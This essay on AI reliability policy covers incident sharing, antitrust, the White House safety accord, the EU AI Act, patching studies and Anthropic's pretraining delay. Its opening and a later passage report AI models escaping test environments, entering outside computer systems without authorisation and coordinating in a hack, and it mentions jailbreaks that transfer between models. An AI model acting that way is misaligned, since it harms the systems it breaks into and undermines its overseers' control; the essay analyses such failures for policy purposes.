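### Learning from other companies' failures

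AI companies have begun to publish accounts of their models' misbehaviour. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside computer systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI described how its agents had coordinated during the Hugging Face attack.

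Any rival can read these accounts and check its own models for the same behaviour. The findings probably apply across companies, since the leading models are built in similar ways and share many weaknesses. But each company decides what to publish and when, much as McDonnell Douglas could keep the DC-10's door fault fairly quiet until the Paris crash. The Princeton researchers want a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, with each incident labelled by the kind of unreliability it involved, so that analysts could pool reports from many companies.

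Such a system would have to deal with a conflict between sharing and liability. The October suits accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked into other companies, the kind of incident OpenAI had described in public two months earlier. If a company's admissions can be used against it in court, its lawyers will advise it to admit less. Aviation reduced this problem by protecting most people who file reports from punishment, while leaving airlines liable for crashes.

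Competition law is another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than companies suggest. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

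The subscribers object to an alleged agreement about how fast to build new products. Such an agreement would leave customers with worse products, whereas telling rivals about a fault usually leads to better ones. American law also limits the antitrust damages that a joint research venture can face if it registers with the government. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might be enough for companies to share information about faults. Without an exemption, an agreement to delay releases until models pass a common test would carry much more legal risk.

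### Proof before release

American law does not require developers to prove that a general-purpose AI model is reliable before selling it. The nearest substitute is the White House accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

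In December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors will assess whether a company's controls work, which is different from measuring how often its models fail. A company with excellent monitoring could still have an agent that gets one refund in fifty wrong.

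The government also has a voluntary process for vetting the most capable models before release. It has not published the criteria, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, so buyers learn nothing about a model's reliability from the fact that it passed. Officials can still stop a sale. In June they applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. But the concern was that people would use the models for hacking, and nobody had found them unreliable.

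Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But developers do most of the assessment themselves and need no approval before release, so these rules are closer to a duty of care than to a drug licence.

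The Act is stricter for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Before selling a system for one of these uses, its maker must show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

A strong objection to approval before sale is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose model will do. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, but the same AI model writes poems and handles insurance claims. Regulators could instead approve particular uses. Similarly, the Princeton researchers propose higher reliability thresholds for an agent that handles payments than for one that helps with internal research. But approving uses would leave out harms that don't belong to any one use, such as an agent breaking out of its test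 environment.

### Do more rivals mean faster repairs?

The closest statistical evidence on competition and rare faults comes from software companies. A security hole often affects several companies at once because their products contain the same code. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compares how quickly companies released patches, the updates that close such holes, when different numbers of companies shared a hole. It separates companies that sold competing products from those that shared the hole but worked in other markets.

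Companies patched a security hole faster when more of their direct rivals had the same hole, and also when more non-rivals had it. The study's design is good because the number of affected companies depends on where the faulty code ended up, which no company chose with patching in mind. Its main weakness is that a hole in many products is likely to be in widely used code, and so to attract more attackers and publicity, which could speed up repairs even without competition.

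The effect of non-rivals suggests that companies were responding to more than the fear of losing customers. Once one company has patched a security hole that others share, attackers can study the patch and use what they learn against the others. A second study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), found that publishing a hole made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Publicity may therefore matter at least as much as the number of rivals.

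A later study of web browser security patches from 2007 to 2016, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), complicates the result. Browser makers give their product away and earn money from advertising, so they compete on quality instead of price. They responded faster to security holes when fewer companies dominated the market, although the advantage shrank when one company became too dominant. A few large rivals did better than many small ones, as in Japan's chip industry.

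Rival AI models also share weaknesses. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a published attack puts pressure on every company to block it, and the first to do so makes the rest look careless. The software studies therefore support some optimism that companies will fix known faults in AI.

These findings are much less useful for the long tail of AI failures. Arora, Forman and colleagues measured how fast companies repaired known security holes, whereas most of the expense in removing rare AI failures is in finding them. Repairs are also less predictable in AI. A conventional patch usually changes a few lines of code, but retraining a model to remove one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere.

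### Work that also helps rivals

Some reliability work benefits every developer, but competition gives each one a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose a method for making agents more consistent costs $100 million to develop and would save each of four companies $60 million. Together they would gain $140 million after paying for it, but a company that paid alone and published the result would lose $40 million. A company might still develop the method if it could keep it secret and use it to win customers, but then the other three companies' products would stay unreliable.

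Chip companies shared the cost of improving manufacturing through Sematech. AI has no equivalent on that scale. Universities such as Princeton do some of the measuring, Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, and governments run testing institutes. AI companies do most of the remaining work.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that rivalry can solve the problem through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and copy its practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. If so, a company that publishes a useful method gets some of its money back through hiring.

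Amodei is describing his own company, so his account is weak evidence of how large the hiring effect is. Mowshowitz, a critic who writes about AI, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that job candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them to fit in. He also objects that a company has to race towards more powerful AI to set this example, which makes its rivals race as well. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leader and that leading speeds up the whole field. The hiring effect is also likely to favour practices that candidates can see from outside, such as publishing risk reports, over months of work on obscure failures.

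### Can a leader afford to wait?

In their July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, more than a thousand employees of AI companies describe "intense competitive pressure" on each company and each country not to slow down alone.

Anthropic has since tried it on a small scale. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

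The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay matters much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the group's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably slightly too low. Anthropic loses little progress because its other research continues. A separate promise not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days could have a larger effect. The group expects this wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

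Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one model of how AI research speeds up, and its makers stress that the uncertainty is wide.

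Critics use such numbers to argue that Anthropic is doing too little. The same numbers are some evidence that a leader could be much more cautious than it usually is, because a short delay sets its research back only a few days. The commercial cost may be higher, since a rival could win customers in the six weeks before the delayed model arrives. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

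Outsiders also cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. The delay was not for reliability testing, since the delayed model did not yet exist, so it is evidence that a leader will sometimes wait but not that it will wait to remove rare failures.

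### The case that customers will pay

The optimistic case depends on businesses wanting agents to work without supervision. Once an agent can replace the checker, its developer can charge for part of the wages saved on every task. In the earlier example, the saving is up to $3 a task, or $3 billion a year for a billion tasks. Rivals would compete for a share of that saving, which could pay for a great deal of testing.

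AI developers can also send an improved model to every customer at once, which engine makers could not do, and a business can switch AI suppliers more easily than an airline can change its fleet. Large buyers could demand guarantees like those the Air Force got from Pratt and GE, with the developer paying for each failure above an agreed rate.

The prize may arrive late, however, because the last few improvements needed before an agent can work alone take the longest. This argument also applies only to failures that customers can count and would pay to avoid.

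### The case that severe failures stay unpriced

A failure that happens once in ten million tasks might never appear in a customer's tests. If it harms outsiders, the customer may not care much about it. Courts would act only after the harm occurs, and a developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the company's expected loss by only $50 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worse for a young company than for one as rich as Google, and worse still if the company doubts that a court would ever blame it.

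Amodei and Mowshowitz, who disagree about much else, both think liability is necessary but not enough on its own. Amodei wants legislation to add risk assessments, compulsory outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, while leaving courts free to award damages. Lifland's group supports those three measures and also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model. It expects officials to face hard judgement calls, though, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

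Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for some of the risk in advance, since an insurer would charge more for a model it considered dangerous. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none for the worst failures. Even ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, at 95% confidence.
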